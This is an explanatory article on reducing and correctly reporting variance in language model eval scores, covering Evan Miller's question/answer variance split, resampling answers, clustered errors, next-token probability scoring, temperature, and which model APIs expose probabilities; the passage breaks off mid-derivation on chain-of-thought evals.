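# Evan Miller on reducing variance in language model evals by resampling answers and using next-token probabilities

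## Two sources of randomness in an eval score

An eval tests a language model, the kind of AI program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, by scoring its answers to a set of questions, often hundreds or thousands of them. The result is usually a single number, the average score. Developers quote these numbers when they release a model, and customers use them to choose between models. But the number is only an estimate. A different set of equally good questions would give a somewhat different average, and so would a second run on the same questions, because a language model normally picks its words partly at random.

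Evan Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explained how to measure and reduce this uncertainty. Miller was then at the AI company Anthropic and had earlier written many articles on A/B testing, which compares two versions of a web page by showing them to random groups of visitors. The paper recommends treating an eval as an experiment, which means reporting a standard error with every score, making that error larger when questions come in related groups, reducing the noise from sampled answers, comparing models question by question, and working out beforehand how small a difference the eval could detect.

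### Splitting the variance

Miller assumes that the questions in an eval were drawn at random from a far larger population of possible questions, which is "hypothetical, infinite, unseen". No real eval is made this way; people who write a maths eval, for example, write the problems they can think of and discard the ones that look bad. The assumption is still useful because most readers of a maths score care about the model's skill at maths, not its record on those particular problems. It gives them a definite quantity to estimate, μ, the average score the model would get over the whole population. But it doesn't correct for biased selection, and none of the paper's error bars would reveal that the writers had favoured algebra over geometry.

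The score on question i then has two parts:

s = x + ε

Here x is the expected score on that question, the average the model would get if it answered the question many times. The other part, ε, is the actual answer's score minus x. If a model gets a question right 70% of the time, and a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one 0, then x is 0.7, and ε is +0.3 for a right answer and −0.7 for a wrong one. Over many attempts, ε averages out to zero. Its variance on this question, which Miller writes σ², is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. For any question scored 0 or 1, the variance is x(1 − x), which is largest (0.25) when x is 0.5 and zero when the model always succeeds or always fails.

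The reported eval score is the plain average of n such scores. Its standard error, the typical distance between the measured average and μ, is

SE = √(Var(s)/n)

where the analyst estimates Var(s) by adding up the squared distances of the n scores from their average and dividing by n − 1. Going 1.96 standard errors to either side of the average gives the usual 95% confidence interval.

So far this is textbook material. The useful step is to look inside Var(s). Since s is a sum, its variance is

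Var(s) = Var(x) + Var(ε) + 2 Cov(x, ε)

The covariance is zero, because luck averages zero on every question, hard or easy, and so a high x goes with neither good luck nor bad. For the same reason the overall variance of the luck is just the average of σ² across questions, E[σ²]. Statisticians call the result the law of total variance. Averaging over n independently drawn questions divides everything by n:

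Var(mean score) = (Var(x) + E[σ²])/n

Var(x), the question variance, is how much the model's expected score varies between questions. E[σ²], the answer variance, is how much the score on a single question varies between sampled answers, averaged over the questions. Miller calls them "variance of the conditional mean" and "mean conditional variance", which are exact names but easy to confuse. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the variance in the same way and calls the parts data noise and prediction noise. Wang credits Miller with bringing the decomposition to language models, but points out that Miller did not measure how large the parts are in practice.

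Separating the two sources is useful because they can be reduced in different ways. Adding questions reduces the noise from both. With a fixed number of questions, an evaluator can still reduce the answer variance by averaging several answers per question, or sometimes remove it by scoring the model's probabilities directly. Neither method changes the question variance, which depends on the model and the population of questions.

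Dividing by n is valid only if the questions are independent draws, and often they are not. A reading-comprehension eval may ask a dozen questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage will tend to miss several of them. Miller corrects for this with a clustered standard error, which adds a term for the correlation of scores within each group. On Anthropic's data for DROP, an eval of this type, the ordinary formula gave a standard error of 0.44 points and the clustered formula gave 1.34.

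The two-source model also leaves out some sources of error. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, lists the wording of the prompt and the choice of grading model, and *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) treats a grading model as a third source of variance, alongside questions and answers. The two-source model is a fair description of a multiple-choice test with an answer key and one fixed prompt.

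### A worked example, and what a single run cannot show

Miller's example assumes that each answer scores 0 or 1 and that x, the model's chance of answering a question correctly, is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The model's average score is therefore 1/2.

The question variance is the average of x² over that range minus the square of the mean, which is 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12. The answer variance is the average of x(1 − x), which is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. The total variance in this eval is 1/12 + 1/6 = 1/4, so two thirds of it comes from randomness in the answers and one third from the choice of questions.

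If a model scores 50% on n = 1,000 questions with one answer to each, the standard error is √(0.25/1,000) = 0.0158, or 1.58 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval is about 47% to 53%. That interval is wide, given that developers sometimes advertise gains of a point or two.

The total of 1/4 owes nothing to the even spread of difficulty. A score of 0 or 1 equals its own square, so the average of s² is the same as the average of s, which is μ. The variance is the average square minus the squared average:

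Var(s) = μ − μ² = μ(1 − μ)

Any model that averages 50% on such an eval has a total variance of 1/4 when it gives one answer per question, but the split between question variance and answer variance can differ. At one extreme, a model always gets half the questions right and always fails the other half, so its question variance is 1/4 and its answer variance is zero. At the other, a model has a 50% chance of getting each question right, so its question variance is zero and its answer variance is 1/4. An evaluator couldn't tell the two models apart from a single run, because both would score about half ones and half zeros, with the same standard error of 1.58 points. Sampling more answers per question would greatly reduce the noise for the second model but wouldn't reduce it at all for the first.

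Estimating the answer variance requires at least two answers per question. If repeated answers to the same question mostly agree, the variance is small. Miller estimates it from earlier data with many answers per question, by computing the variance of the answers within each question (dividing by K − 1, where K is the number of answers) and averaging over the questions.

Real evals with equal scores do differ in this respect. *New Report*, a 2026 summary of research at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes two tasks on which a set of language models averaged roughly 83%. One consists of word problems about simple tables, and the other involves judging whether logical arguments are valid. The models were more consistent from one attempt to the next on the table problems than on the logic task, but their performance differed more from problem to problem.

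For scores that can fall between 0 and 1, such as partial credit, μ(1 − μ) is an upper limit on the variance, because squaring a fraction makes it smaller. Miller found that the report on Meta's Llama 3 models also used the 0/1 formula for fractional scores, which tends to make the error bars too wide.

### Which questions the claim is about

The target so far has been μ, the score over the whole population. An evaluator may instead want to know only how the model does on the questions in the eval. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026), the study behind the NIST summary, calls the first target generalized accuracy and the second benchmark accuracy.

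The change of target changes the error bar. If the questions are fixed, their difficulty is no longer a matter of chance, and the only thing that could come out differently on another run is the luck of the answers. Each question's average over K independent answers has variance σ²/K. The eval score adds up n of these and divides by n, so its variance is the sum of the σ²/K divided by n², which is

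Var(mean score, fixed questions) = E[σ²]/(nK)

with E[σ²] now the average over the n questions actually in the eval. In the worked example, with one answer to each of 1,000 questions, that makes a standard error of 1.29 points instead of 1.58. For a model that always gives the same answer it is zero, since one run settles the matter.

Wang illustrates the difference with an example. On 100 true-or-false questions, model A gets 50 right and model B gets 52, and both answer with no randomness. B is certainly better on those 100 questions, but the result is very weak evidence that B is better at questions of this kind. If a model has an even chance of knowing the answer to each newly drawn question, the number it gets right out of 100 has a standard deviation of 5, so gaps of two questions are common.

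Fixed questions are the right target when those particular questions matter in themselves. Wang mentions a driving theory test whose questions are public, and a list of important open problems, where solving any one is valuable in itself. The same largely applies to a company that checks a new model against its own unchanging list of customer tasks, and to anyone who wants to know whether a published score will come out the same on a rerun. Nearly every other claim people make about evals, such as "better at coding" or "weaker at biology", is about more than the listed questions, so both variances count. Wang is firm that most evals are of this second kind. NIST lets evaluators choose and asks them to state their choice, which is reasonable, though readers who see a bare score in a table will nearly always take it as a measure of skill.

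The ordinary standard error includes question variance, so it is too wide for a claim about a fixed set of questions. In NIST's comparison of models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the ordinary formula gives much wider intervals than benchmark accuracy requires, and some pairs of models differ significantly on those questions but not on the wider population of questions. An error bar based on the spread of repeated runs is too narrow for a claim about skill, because it leaves out question variance. Wang criticises Terminal-Bench, a test of AI agents with fewer than 100 tasks, for confidence intervals that reflect only the answer noise.

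The spread between whole runs is also a poor way to measure answer variance. Wang simulated 100 questions with five answers each and estimated this variance both from the five run averages and from the disagreement among answers within each question. Both estimates are right on average, but the one from run averages had about 500 times the variance. Neither method works with only one answer per question. In that case, the ordinary standard error can serve as a cautious estimate of the answer noise, since answer variance can never exceed total variance.

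### When the eval is small

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, object to the confidence intervals Miller recommends. Those intervals rely on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent draws approximately follows a bell curve. But many newer evals have few draws. MLE-Bench has 75 machine-learning competitions, and LiveBench averages about 55 questions per task.

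Bowyer and colleagues tested this by simulating evals in which they knew the model's true accuracy. They drew 100 accuracies evenly between 0 and 1, generated 200 sets of results for each at sizes of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, and counted how often the 95% interval contained the true accuracy. At 100 questions it did so 92.5% of the time, so it missed 7.5% of the time instead of 5%. This defect is real but not disastrous, and it gets worse as the eval shrinks. The method breaks down entirely at extreme scores. For example, a model that answers 20 out of 20 questions correctly gets a standard error of zero, as though its skill were known exactly. For the same result, the Wilson interval, an older formula that Bowyer and colleagues recommend along with simple Bayesian methods, gives about 84% to 100%. They decline to name a size at which the usual intervals become safe, but they accept them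 for evals with thousands of questions.

The decomposition still holds in a small eval. The derivation above doesn't rely on a normal distribution, so the variance of the mean is (Var(x) + E[σ²])/n whether there are 10 questions or 10,000. However, the step from an estimated variance to a confidence interval fails when the eval is small.

Bowyer and colleagues use the same two layers in their Bayesian model for grouped questions. The model draws a success rate for each group from a distribution with mean θ and concentration d, then draws right and wrong answers at that rate. If we treat each question as a group and its repeated answers as the members, the question variance is θ(1 − θ)/(d + 1) and the answer variance is d times as large. Setting θ = 1/2 and d = 2 gives Miller's evenly spread difficulty, with a question variance of 1/12 and an answer variance of 1/6.

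## Averaging several answers to each question

Miller's first method for reducing answer variance is to ask the model each question K times and average the K scores. A model that succeeds in three attempts out of four scores 0.75 on that question. The eval score is still the average over the n questions, and its standard error comes from applying the usual formula to the n question averages. Miller calls this resampling, but it requires new answers from the model, unlike the statistical bootstrap, which redraws from existing data.

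On any one question, every answer has the same expected score x and its own luck ε, so the average of K answers is x plus the average of K separate pieces of luck. If the answers are independent, the sum of those pieces has variance Kσ². Dividing the sum by K divides its variance by K², which leaves σ²/K. Averaging does nothing to x, because x is the same in all K answers. The variance of the eval score is therefore

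Var(mean score) = (Var(x) + E[σ²]/K)/n

How much averaging reduces variance depends on whether the answers are sampled independently. If a provider stored the model's first answer and returned it on every later request, the evaluator would get K identical scores, and their average would have the same variance as a single score.

The evaluator also has to average the scores rather than take a majority vote among the answers. If a model has a 70% chance of answering correctly, the majority of three answers is correct with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or about 78%. This is the accuracy of a system that votes, so voting is the right choice only when the deployed product also votes. *Bootstrap Confidence Intervals for LLM Evaluation* (2026), a post on the engineering blog of the job site Indeed, simulated an eval with 200 questions and a true accuracy of 70%. With five answers per question,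 95% intervals based on the question averages contained the true accuracy in 94.7% of trials. Intervals based on the most common answer contained it in 6.7% of trials with three answers per question, and in practically none with five.

### How many answers are enough

Extra answers reduce only the second term of the formula, E[σ²]/K. Miller therefore suggests increasing K only until this term is far below Var(x), since a larger K then makes little difference to the standard error.

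In the example with evenly spread difficulty, Var(x) is 1/12 and E[σ²] is 1/6, so the rule requires K to be much larger than 2. Dividing the variance with K answers by the variance with one answer gives

(1/12 + 1/(6K)) ÷ (1/4) = (1 + 2/K)/3

The table applies this factor to an eval of 1,000 questions. Its last column gives the standard error for the same total number of answers if each answer came from a different question.

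| Answers per question (K) | Cut in variance | Standard error, 1,000 questions (points) | Standard error, 1,000 × K different questions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1.29 | 1.12 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 1.12 | 0.79 |
| 6 | 5/9 | 1.05 | 0.65 |
| no limit | 2/3 | 0.91 | approaches 0 |

Adding a second answer to each question cuts the standard error by 0.29 points. Going from four answers per question to six takes another 2,000 answers and cuts it by less than 0.1 points.

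Miller doesn't quantify "far below". If E[σ²]/K is a fraction r of Var(x), the standard error is √(1 + r) times its floor. At K = 6 in the example, r is 1/3 and the standard error is 15% above the floor. Getting within 5% of the floor takes about 20 answers per question. Few evaluators would think the extra answers worthwhile, since they reduce the standard error by only a tenth of a point compared with K = 6.

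The right K can be very different for other evals. If a model always gives the same answer to the same question, one answer is enough. If every question is equally hard for the model, Var(x) is zero and no K satisfies the rule. In that unusual case, another answer to the same question reduces variance as much as a new question does.

### The error of pooling

In the example, the standard error with four answers to each of 1,000 questions is 1.12 points. Putting all 4,000 scores into the ordinary formula as if they were independent gives √(0.25/4,000), or 0.79 points. This is too low, because the standard error can't fall below 0.91 points even with unlimited answers to each question.

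The mistake is that four answers to one question share that question's difficulty. They form a group, just like several questions about one reading passage, and Miller's clustered standard error, with each question as its own group, gives practically the same result as the standard error over question averages. The size of the mistake depends on ρ, the share of the single-answer variance that comes from the questions:

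correct standard error = pooled standard error × √(1 + (K − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is 1/3, so at K = 4 the correct standard error is √2 times the pooled one. The pooled figure understates the error more as K grows, and an evaluator could make it as small as they liked by repeatedly asking the same 1,000 questions.

Nor is pooling right for someone who cares only about those 1,000 questions. For that target the standard error is √((1/6)/4,000), or 0.65 points.

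Some developers go further and calculate error bars only from the spread between repeated runs, a mistake Wang criticises in Terminal-Bench. Messing finds the same mistake in the published error bars of several other benchmarks, including MLE-bench and PaperBench, and notes OpenAI's warning that its resampling of attempts "can lead to overly tight confidence intervals". On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the published intervals separate 4 of the 16 neighbouring pairs in a ranking of 17 models. Messing's wider intervals, which also account for the choice of tasks and the software that connects the model to its tools, separate none of these pairs.

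### Estimating the two variances from a pilot

The stopping rule requires estimates of both variances, which an evaluator can get from a pilot.

Suppose a pilot study asks a model 300 questions twice each. The model gets 100 right both times, 100 wrong both times, and 100 right only once, as expected if difficulty is evenly spread. The answer variance is the average of the variances within each question. That variance is zero for the 200 questions where both answers got the same score. For the other 100, the scores are 1 and 0 and their average is 0.5, so dividing the sum of squared deviations by K − 1 gives (0.25 + 0.25)/1 = 0.5. Averaging over all 300 questions gives an estimate of 1/6, which is correct.

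The divisor is K − 1 because the evaluator doesn't know x and has to measure distances from the answers' average. That average tends to be closer to the answers than x is, so the squared distances add up to (K − 1)σ² on average instead of Kσ². In a pilot with two answers per question, dividing by K would halve the estimate.

The question variance needs a correction too. The averages for the 300 questions are 1, 0.5 and 0 in equal numbers, so their variance is 1/6, twice the true 1/12. The excess comes from chance variation in the answers, which averaging only two per question doesn't fully remove. It equals E[σ²]/K, here 1/12, and subtracting it gives the true variance.

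Miller leaves out this subtraction in his appendix on estimation. He assumes that the earlier data have many answers per question, which makes the randomness left in each question's average negligible. It is not negligible with only two answers per question. In this pilot, an evaluator who skipped the subtraction would think the two variances were equal, when the answer variance is twice as large, and would stop adding answers too soon. The subtraction can give a negative number when questions barely differ in difficulty, and evaluators usually treat that as zero.

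Averaging several answers to each question still leaves some variance from random sampling. The evaluator should subtract this variance only when planning an eval. The standard error of a reported score should include it, because it is a real source of error in that score.

### A measurement on coding problems

Question difficulty in real evals can be far from the even spread that makes the arithmetic easy. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured both variances on problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. They took the 100 newest free problems in March 2026 and later dropped one because some responses to it were missing. Sixteen models from five providers attempted each of the remaining 99 problems five times under each of two prompts, and LeetCode's judge accepted or rejected every program. The researchers set the sampling temperature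 to 0.3 for nearly all the models. A higher temperature makes a model's choice of words more random.

They give a ceiling on the gain from repeats, 1 + E[σ²]/Var(x), which is the variance with one answer per problem divided by the variance with unlimited answers. With evenly spread difficulty, the ceiling is 3. On the LeetCode problems, the median across models was 1.34, and the range was from 1.05 for Qwen-Turbo to 1.71 for Gemini 3 Flash. These figures exclude two models that ran under inconsistent or uncontrollable settings. The width of a confidence interval is proportional to the square root of the variance, so unlimited repeats would narrow the interval by only 14% for the median model and 23% at most. Five runs would already narrow the median model's interval by about 11%.

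The gain is small because the models were consistent. On average, a model passed all five attempts or failed all five on about 80% of the problems, so there was little random variation to average out.

The same consistency made pooling very misleading. GPT-4.1 solved about 60% of the 99 problems, and the pooled 95% interval around its score was 8.6 points wide. The correct interval was 18.2 points wide for new problems of the same kind and 4.1 points wide for those 99 alone. Across the models, pooled intervals were about half the correct width for new problems and about twice the correct width for the 99. With correct intervals, Zhou and colleagues could not distinguish the two models in 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs in their ranking.

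These figures come from one benchmark at one low temperature. Evals that give a model several tries at each coding problem commonly use temperatures of 0.6 to 1, where answers vary more. Wang found that answer noise usually exceeds question noise when comparing pairs of models at temperatures of 0.7 to 1. A benchmark with more problems of medium difficulty would also have a higher ceiling. The 14% is therefore a poor guide to other evals, but the method for finding it works for them too.

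A pilot would give a better but still rough guide. Zhou and colleagues estimated the ceiling from two or three runs on half of the problems and checked it against the other half. Their estimates were off by 0.18 to 0.27 on average, a large error given that the median ceiling is only 0.34 above 1. A pilot that small can show whether repeats are nearly useless or very useful, but it is too imprecise for choosing between four answers and six.

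### More answers or more questions

In the table above, asking 4,000 different questions once each gives a standard error of 0.79 points, against 1.12 for asking 1,000 questions four times each. In general, for the same number of answers, repeating questions adds Var(x)(1 − 1/K)/n to the variance, so new questions are always at least as good as repeats if they cost nothing.

Good questions do cost something, because people have to write and check them. Zhou and colleagues work out the best K when each question costs c_q to produce and each answer costs c_a. A budget B then pays for n = B/(c_q + K·c_a) questions. Putting this n into the variance formula gives

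(Var(x) + E[σ²]/K)(c_q + K·c_a)/B

Multiplied out, this has one term that grows with K, Var(x)·c_a·K, and one that shrinks, E[σ²]·c_q/K. The total is smallest when the two are equal, which happens at

K* = √(E[σ²]·c_q / (Var(x)·c_a))

On the LeetCode problems, they put the ratio of answer variance to question variance at 0.28, so K* is 0.53 times the square root of c_q/c_a. Five answers per problem are optimal when a problem costs as much as 88 answers. They say that extra answers become worthwhile when a problem costs more than about 3.5 answers, where K* passes 1. But K has to be a whole number if every question gets the same number of answers, and comparing K = 1 with K = 2 puts the threshold at about 7. Getting K somewhat wrong does little harm. If problems cost ten times as much as the evaluator assumed, using five answers per problem instead of the optimal 16 widens the interval by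 only 1.3%.

Many evaluators, though, are running a published eval and can't add questions to it. They can only sample more answers to each question, so Miller's stopping rule is the right one for them.

If an evaluator has more questions than they can ask, repeating questions is a poor use of model calls. Messing compared ways of allocating a fixed number of calls on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. Asking each question three times gave 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of an allocation planned from a pilot. The planned allocation used new questions first and, when the pool of 200 ran out, new wordings of the prompt. Because it varied both questions and wordings, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of repeating questions.

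Jo and Wilson (2026), in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, advise against plain repeats because the luck in the answers averages out as the number of questions grows. That is true, but question variance shrinks at the same rate, so it is no argument against repeats when the number of questions is fixed. They propose a good alternative, which is to ask each question in at least three wordings. This averages out the luck just as repeats do and also reduces the effect of any one phrasing.

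New questions help this much only if they aren't variants of old ones. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested this on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school maths problems in which each template produces many variants. Across repeated draws of 100 problems, a small maths model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when every problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the problems came from only 10 templates. The template accounted for about three quarters of the variance in the model's success rate, so another variant of an old template added little more information than another answer to an old question.

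## Scoring next-token probabilities instead of lowering the temperature

At least for evals where the model can answer without first writing out its reasoning, Miller's second method eliminates the answer variance, which resampling can only reduce. The evaluator scores the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers instead of sampling an answer.

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software then draws one at random. Take a question with four options, where the prompt asks for a single letter and the right answer is B. Suppose the model gives A a probability of 0.20, B 0.55, C 0.15 and D 0.10. An ordinary eval draws one letter, so the model scores 1 with probability 0.55 and 0 otherwise, and the answer variance on this question is 0.55 × 0.45, or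 about 0.25. Under Miller's method the model simply scores 0.55. That is x, the average it would get over endless attempts, and finding it takes one call to the model and one token of output. (Interfaces usually report the natural logarithm of the probability, here −0.598, which the evaluator has to convert back.)

If p is the probability of the correct letter, then s = x = p and ε = 0 on every question, which leaves

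Var(mean score) = Var(p)/n

The standard error comes from applying the usual formula to the n probabilities. When question difficulty is evenly spread, Var(p) is 1/12, so an eval of 1,000 questions has a standard error of 0.91 percentage points. Resampling would need an unlimited number of answers per question to get the standard error this low, while this method needs one call per question.

### Scoring the most probable option

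Many evals already use next-token probabilities, but only to pick the most probable option letter, which they treat as the model's answer and mark right or wrong. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, call this first-token scoring the most common way to measure accuracy on multiple-choice questions. In the example above, the model gets the full point because B has the highest probability, and it still would if B had 0.30 and the other three letters slightly less.

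This is the score the model would get at temperature zero, where it always takes the most probable token (assuming that token is one of the letters). It has no answer variance, but it doesn't reduce the total variance the way Miller's method does, because rounding each probability to 0 or 1 spreads the question scores further apart. An evaluator who scores this way already has the probabilities Miller's method needs, but uses them only to find the most probable letter.

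The two scores can lead to different conclusions about the same models. Wang, who measured the noise in evals (and isn't the Wang of *My Answer is C*), imagines 100 true-or-false questions on which model A has a 60% chance of being right on each and model B has 61%. B has the higher expected score, and enough sampling would show this. If each model gives its most probable answer, both score 100%. With one sampled answer per question, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 7 points, which is too large to detect a 1-point difference.

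Wang thinks developers should score the most probable answer when they want the best possible result on a particular eval. In that setting, expected scores can also overstate an improvement. If a change raised a model's chance of success from 60% to 90% on every question, its expected score would rise by 30 points, but a majority vote among the old model's answers would already have scored close to 100%. The change might only have made the model give its most probable answer more often. But most chatbot users get one sampled answer, so for them the rise is a real improvement.

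### What a lower temperature does to the variance

Temperature raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1, so T = 1 changes nothing. In the four-option example, B's probability rises from 0.55 to 0.81 at T = 0.5 and to 0.99 at T = 0.2, and at T = 0 the model always answers B. Because answers vary less at lower temperatures, an evaluator who wants steadier scores might turn the temperature down.

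Miller advises against lowering the temperature, under the heading "Don't touch the thermostat!", and gives two examples with true-or-false questions that the model answers in one token. At T = 0 the model is always right on questions where x was above 1/2 and always wrong on the rest. In the first example x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and in the second between 1/3 and 1. The table shows the full calculations for both and adds the answer variance and the standard error for 1,000 questions.

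| Spread of x at T = 1 | Method | Mean score | Question variance | Answer variance | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | One answer, T = 1 | 50% | 1/12 | 1/6 | 1.58 |
| 0 to 1 | One answer, T = 0 | 50% | 1/4 | 0 | 1.58 |
| 0 to 1 | Probabilities, T = 1 | 50% | 1/12 | 0 | 0.91 |
| 1/3 to 1 | One answer, T = 1 | 66.7% | 1/27 | 5/27 | 1.49 |
| 1/3 to 1 | One answer, T = 0 | 75% | 3/16 | 0 | 1.37 |
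| 1/3 to 1 | Probabilities, T = 1 | 66.7% | 1/27 | 0 | 0.61 |

In the first example, lowering the temperature to T = 0 removes the answer variance but triples the question variance, so the total stays at 1/4. Two thirds of the variance at T = 1 comes from the answers, and the evaluator could reduce that part by resampling or by scoring probabilities. At T = 0 all of the variance comes from the questions, so the evaluator can reduce it only by adding more questions.

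The second example is worse because lowering the temperature also changes the expected score. Three quarters of the range from 1/3 to 1 lies above 1/2, so the model gets 75% of the questions right at T = 0, against an average of 66.7% at T = 1. (The paper prints the proportion as 1/4, which must be a slip, since it gives the mean as 3/4 two lines later. The variance is 3/16 either way.) The question variance grows about fivefold, from 1/27 to 3/16. The standard error with one answer per question falls slightly, from 1.49 points to 1.37, but the score rises by 8.3 points, about six times the new standard error. The new score is therefore badly wrong as an estimate of performance at T = 1, and its error bar doesn't account for the shift.

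The total variance barely changes because a single answer scored 0 or 1 always has a total variance of μ(1 − μ), where μ is the mean score. Temperature can therefore change the standard error of an eval with one answer per question only by changing the mean score. If the mean stays the same, lowering the temperature increases question variance by as much as it reduces answer variance.

Wang found much the same pattern in real data from CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about short programs. At a temperature of 0.8, most of the noise came from the answers, and at 0.2 most came from the questions, but the total was about the same. Wang measured the difference in score between pairs of models, so the μ(1 − μ) identity doesn't guarantee this result. Wang reports that for models that wrote out a chain of thought, the total noise at low temperature didn't follow the usual pattern.

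Wang also points out that, of the usual ways to reduce noise in the answers, only averaging and fixing the random seed leave the expected score unchanged. But fixing the seed makes results repeatable only for exactly the same model.

Miller allows one exception, when the purpose is to study the model at the new temperature. A company whose product runs at T = 0 should test it at T = 0, because that is the temperature its customers will use. In the second example, 75% would then be the correct score and 66.7% would be biased. The question variance would still be 3/16, but it would be a property of the product that a different method could not avoid.

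### When the first token isn't the answer

Scoring next-token probabilities requires a prompt that, in Miller's words, "induces a model to produce its answer in its first token". Chatbots often begin with something else, such as "Sure" or "The correct answer is", so some of the probability goes to tokens that aren't answer options.

Suppose the model in the four-option example gives "Sure" a probability of 0.30 and divides the other 0.70 among the letters in the same proportions as before, so that B has 0.385. Using 0.385 as the score would treat every reply that begins with "Sure" as wrong. Dividing it by 0.70 restores the original 0.55, but this is right only if the model would also pick B 55% of the time after "Sure", which can't be determined from the first-token probabilities. If the 0.30 belongs instead to the opening of a refusal, 0.385 is the better score, because a refusal earns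 no points. The evaluator has to check what the model writes next before choosing between the two scores.

Wang, Ma and colleagues tested six open-weight chatbots from 2023 and early 2024, all from Meta's Llama 2 family or Mistral. They measured how often the option letter with the highest first-token probability differed from the option chosen in the written reply, which they identified with a trained classifier. The models wrote at temperature zero, so random sampling didn't cause the disagreements. When the prompt asked for only a single letter, the two choices differed on 51.4% of MMLU questions for the smallest Llama 2 model, which scored 41.0% by its text and 34.9% by its first token. For Mistral's Mixtral, they differed on 9.0% of questions, and the scores were 66.3% by text and 65.9% by first token.

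The gap was sometimes wider on 414 opinion questions from Pew Research Center surveys, partly because models refused to give opinions. The smallest Llama 2 model's first-token choice differed from its written answer on up to about two thirds of them. When the prompt included a sample question with the answer "C", the first-token method picked C about 85% of the time for the largest Llama 2 model, while the choices in its written replies were spread more evenly. Refusals could also make first-token scores too high. On MMLU's questions about moral scenarios, the smallest Llama 2 model refused every question in writing, so first-token scoring gave it credit for answers that no user would have received.

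Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, found an even larger gap for Google's Gemma 7B. Its first-token choice differed from its written one on 56.8% of MMLU questions, and its accuracy was 30.2% by first token and 50.8% by text. These mismatches arose partly because the first token was often not the answer letter. Gemma usually began its reply with "Answer:", so the letter came third, and the Llama 2 models began with a space, so it came second. The letters had only leftover probability at the first position, and there was no reason to expect their ranking there to match the written answer. Reading the probabilities at those later positions made the choices slightly more stable when the researchers altered the questions, but still less stable than the written answers.

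These figures are dated because the models are small and old. In both studies the mismatch was lowest for models that followed the formatting instruction well, and within the Llama 2 family it fell as the models grew, so a recent model that reliably replies with a bare letter should do much better. The studies also tested most-probable-option scoring, not Miller's expected score, so we can't infer from a 50% mismatch how far off an average of p would be. But the cause of the mismatch would also affect Miller's score, because if the answer letter is the third token, the first token's probabilities are the wrong ones to average.

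An evaluator can check for this with little compute by sampling one full reply per question on part of the eval, at the temperature the probabilities refer to, then grading the replies and subtracting each question's p from its score. If p is the model's real chance of success, the differences should average about zero. With 300 questions of evenly spread difficulty, the standard error of that average is √((1/6)/300), or 2.4 points, so an average difference of more than about 5 points suggests that p is not the model's real chance of success. A gap the size of Gemma's would be obvious. The check could miss a gap of a point or two, which matters if the evaluator wants to distinguish models whose scores are that close.

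### Which current models allow it

Evaluators who run an open-weight model on their own computers can read every next-token probability. With commercial models, they can see only what the developer's interface returns, and the leading developers have become more restrictive since Miller wrote his paper.

GPT-5.2 accepts a temperature and returns token probabilities only when its reasoning effort, which controls how much it reasons before replying, is set to "none", according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*. A request that includes either parameter fails at any other setting, and at every setting on the original GPT-5 models. The same rule applies to the newer GPT-6 family, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can run with no reasoning, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol can't, so evaluators can't read those two models' token probabilities or change their temperature.

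Even where OpenAI allows requests for token probabilities, the response may not include the one Miller's score needs, which is the probability of the correct letter. If the model draws a wrong letter, a response that covers only the drawn token omits it, so the evaluator has to request a list of the most probable tokens. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users reported server errors when they requested two or more tokens per position from GPT-5.2 and some later models, though requests for the drawn token alone worked. A later poster reported that requests for a list of 20 had started working on GPT-5.4 but still failed on its smaller version. These reports come from a few users' tests, and OpenAI may since have fixed the faults, but they are a good reason to try a handful of requests before planning an eval that depends on these probabilities.

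Anthropic offers less. Its *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, which documents a way to call Claude models through OpenAI's software, says that requests for token probabilities are ignored and that the response field for them is always empty. It also says that any temperature below 1 causes an error on Claude 4.7 and later models. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) show that the restriction also applies outside OpenAI's software, with non-default temperatures causing the same error on Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5. In August 2026 the company removed the temperature setting from its main Python software. In October it warned that code that sets a temperature could also fail on the new Claude Haiku 5.5, though the older Sonnet 4.6 still accepts the setting.

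Even if Anthropic returned next-token probabilities, reasoning would interfere with scoring them on some of these models. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* says that users can't turn off the model's thinking and that any response may start with it, so the first token may not be an answer letter. Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, also always has thinking on.

Miller advised scoring next-token probabilities when they are available and the eval needs no generated text, and resampling otherwise. He advised against adjusting the temperature to reduce variance in either case. With the recent Claude models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, evaluators can't lower the temperature or score the probabilities through the interface, which leaves resampling. Anthropic's compatibility layer returns only one answer per request, so K answers to each of n questions take nK requests.

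## Chain-of-thought evals and comparisons between models

Many evals let a model write out its reasoning before it answers, because this usually raises its score. Miller doesn't say explicitly why next-token scoring is unsuitable for these chain-of-thought evals, but the reason follows from his definitions.

In the four-option example, the model gave B a probability of 0.55 straight after the question, and that number was x, its expected score. If the model reasons first, the probability of B depends on what it has just written. Let P(r) be the probability that the model writes the chain r, and q(r) the probability of the correct letter after that chain. The expected score is then

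x = Σ P(r)·q(r)

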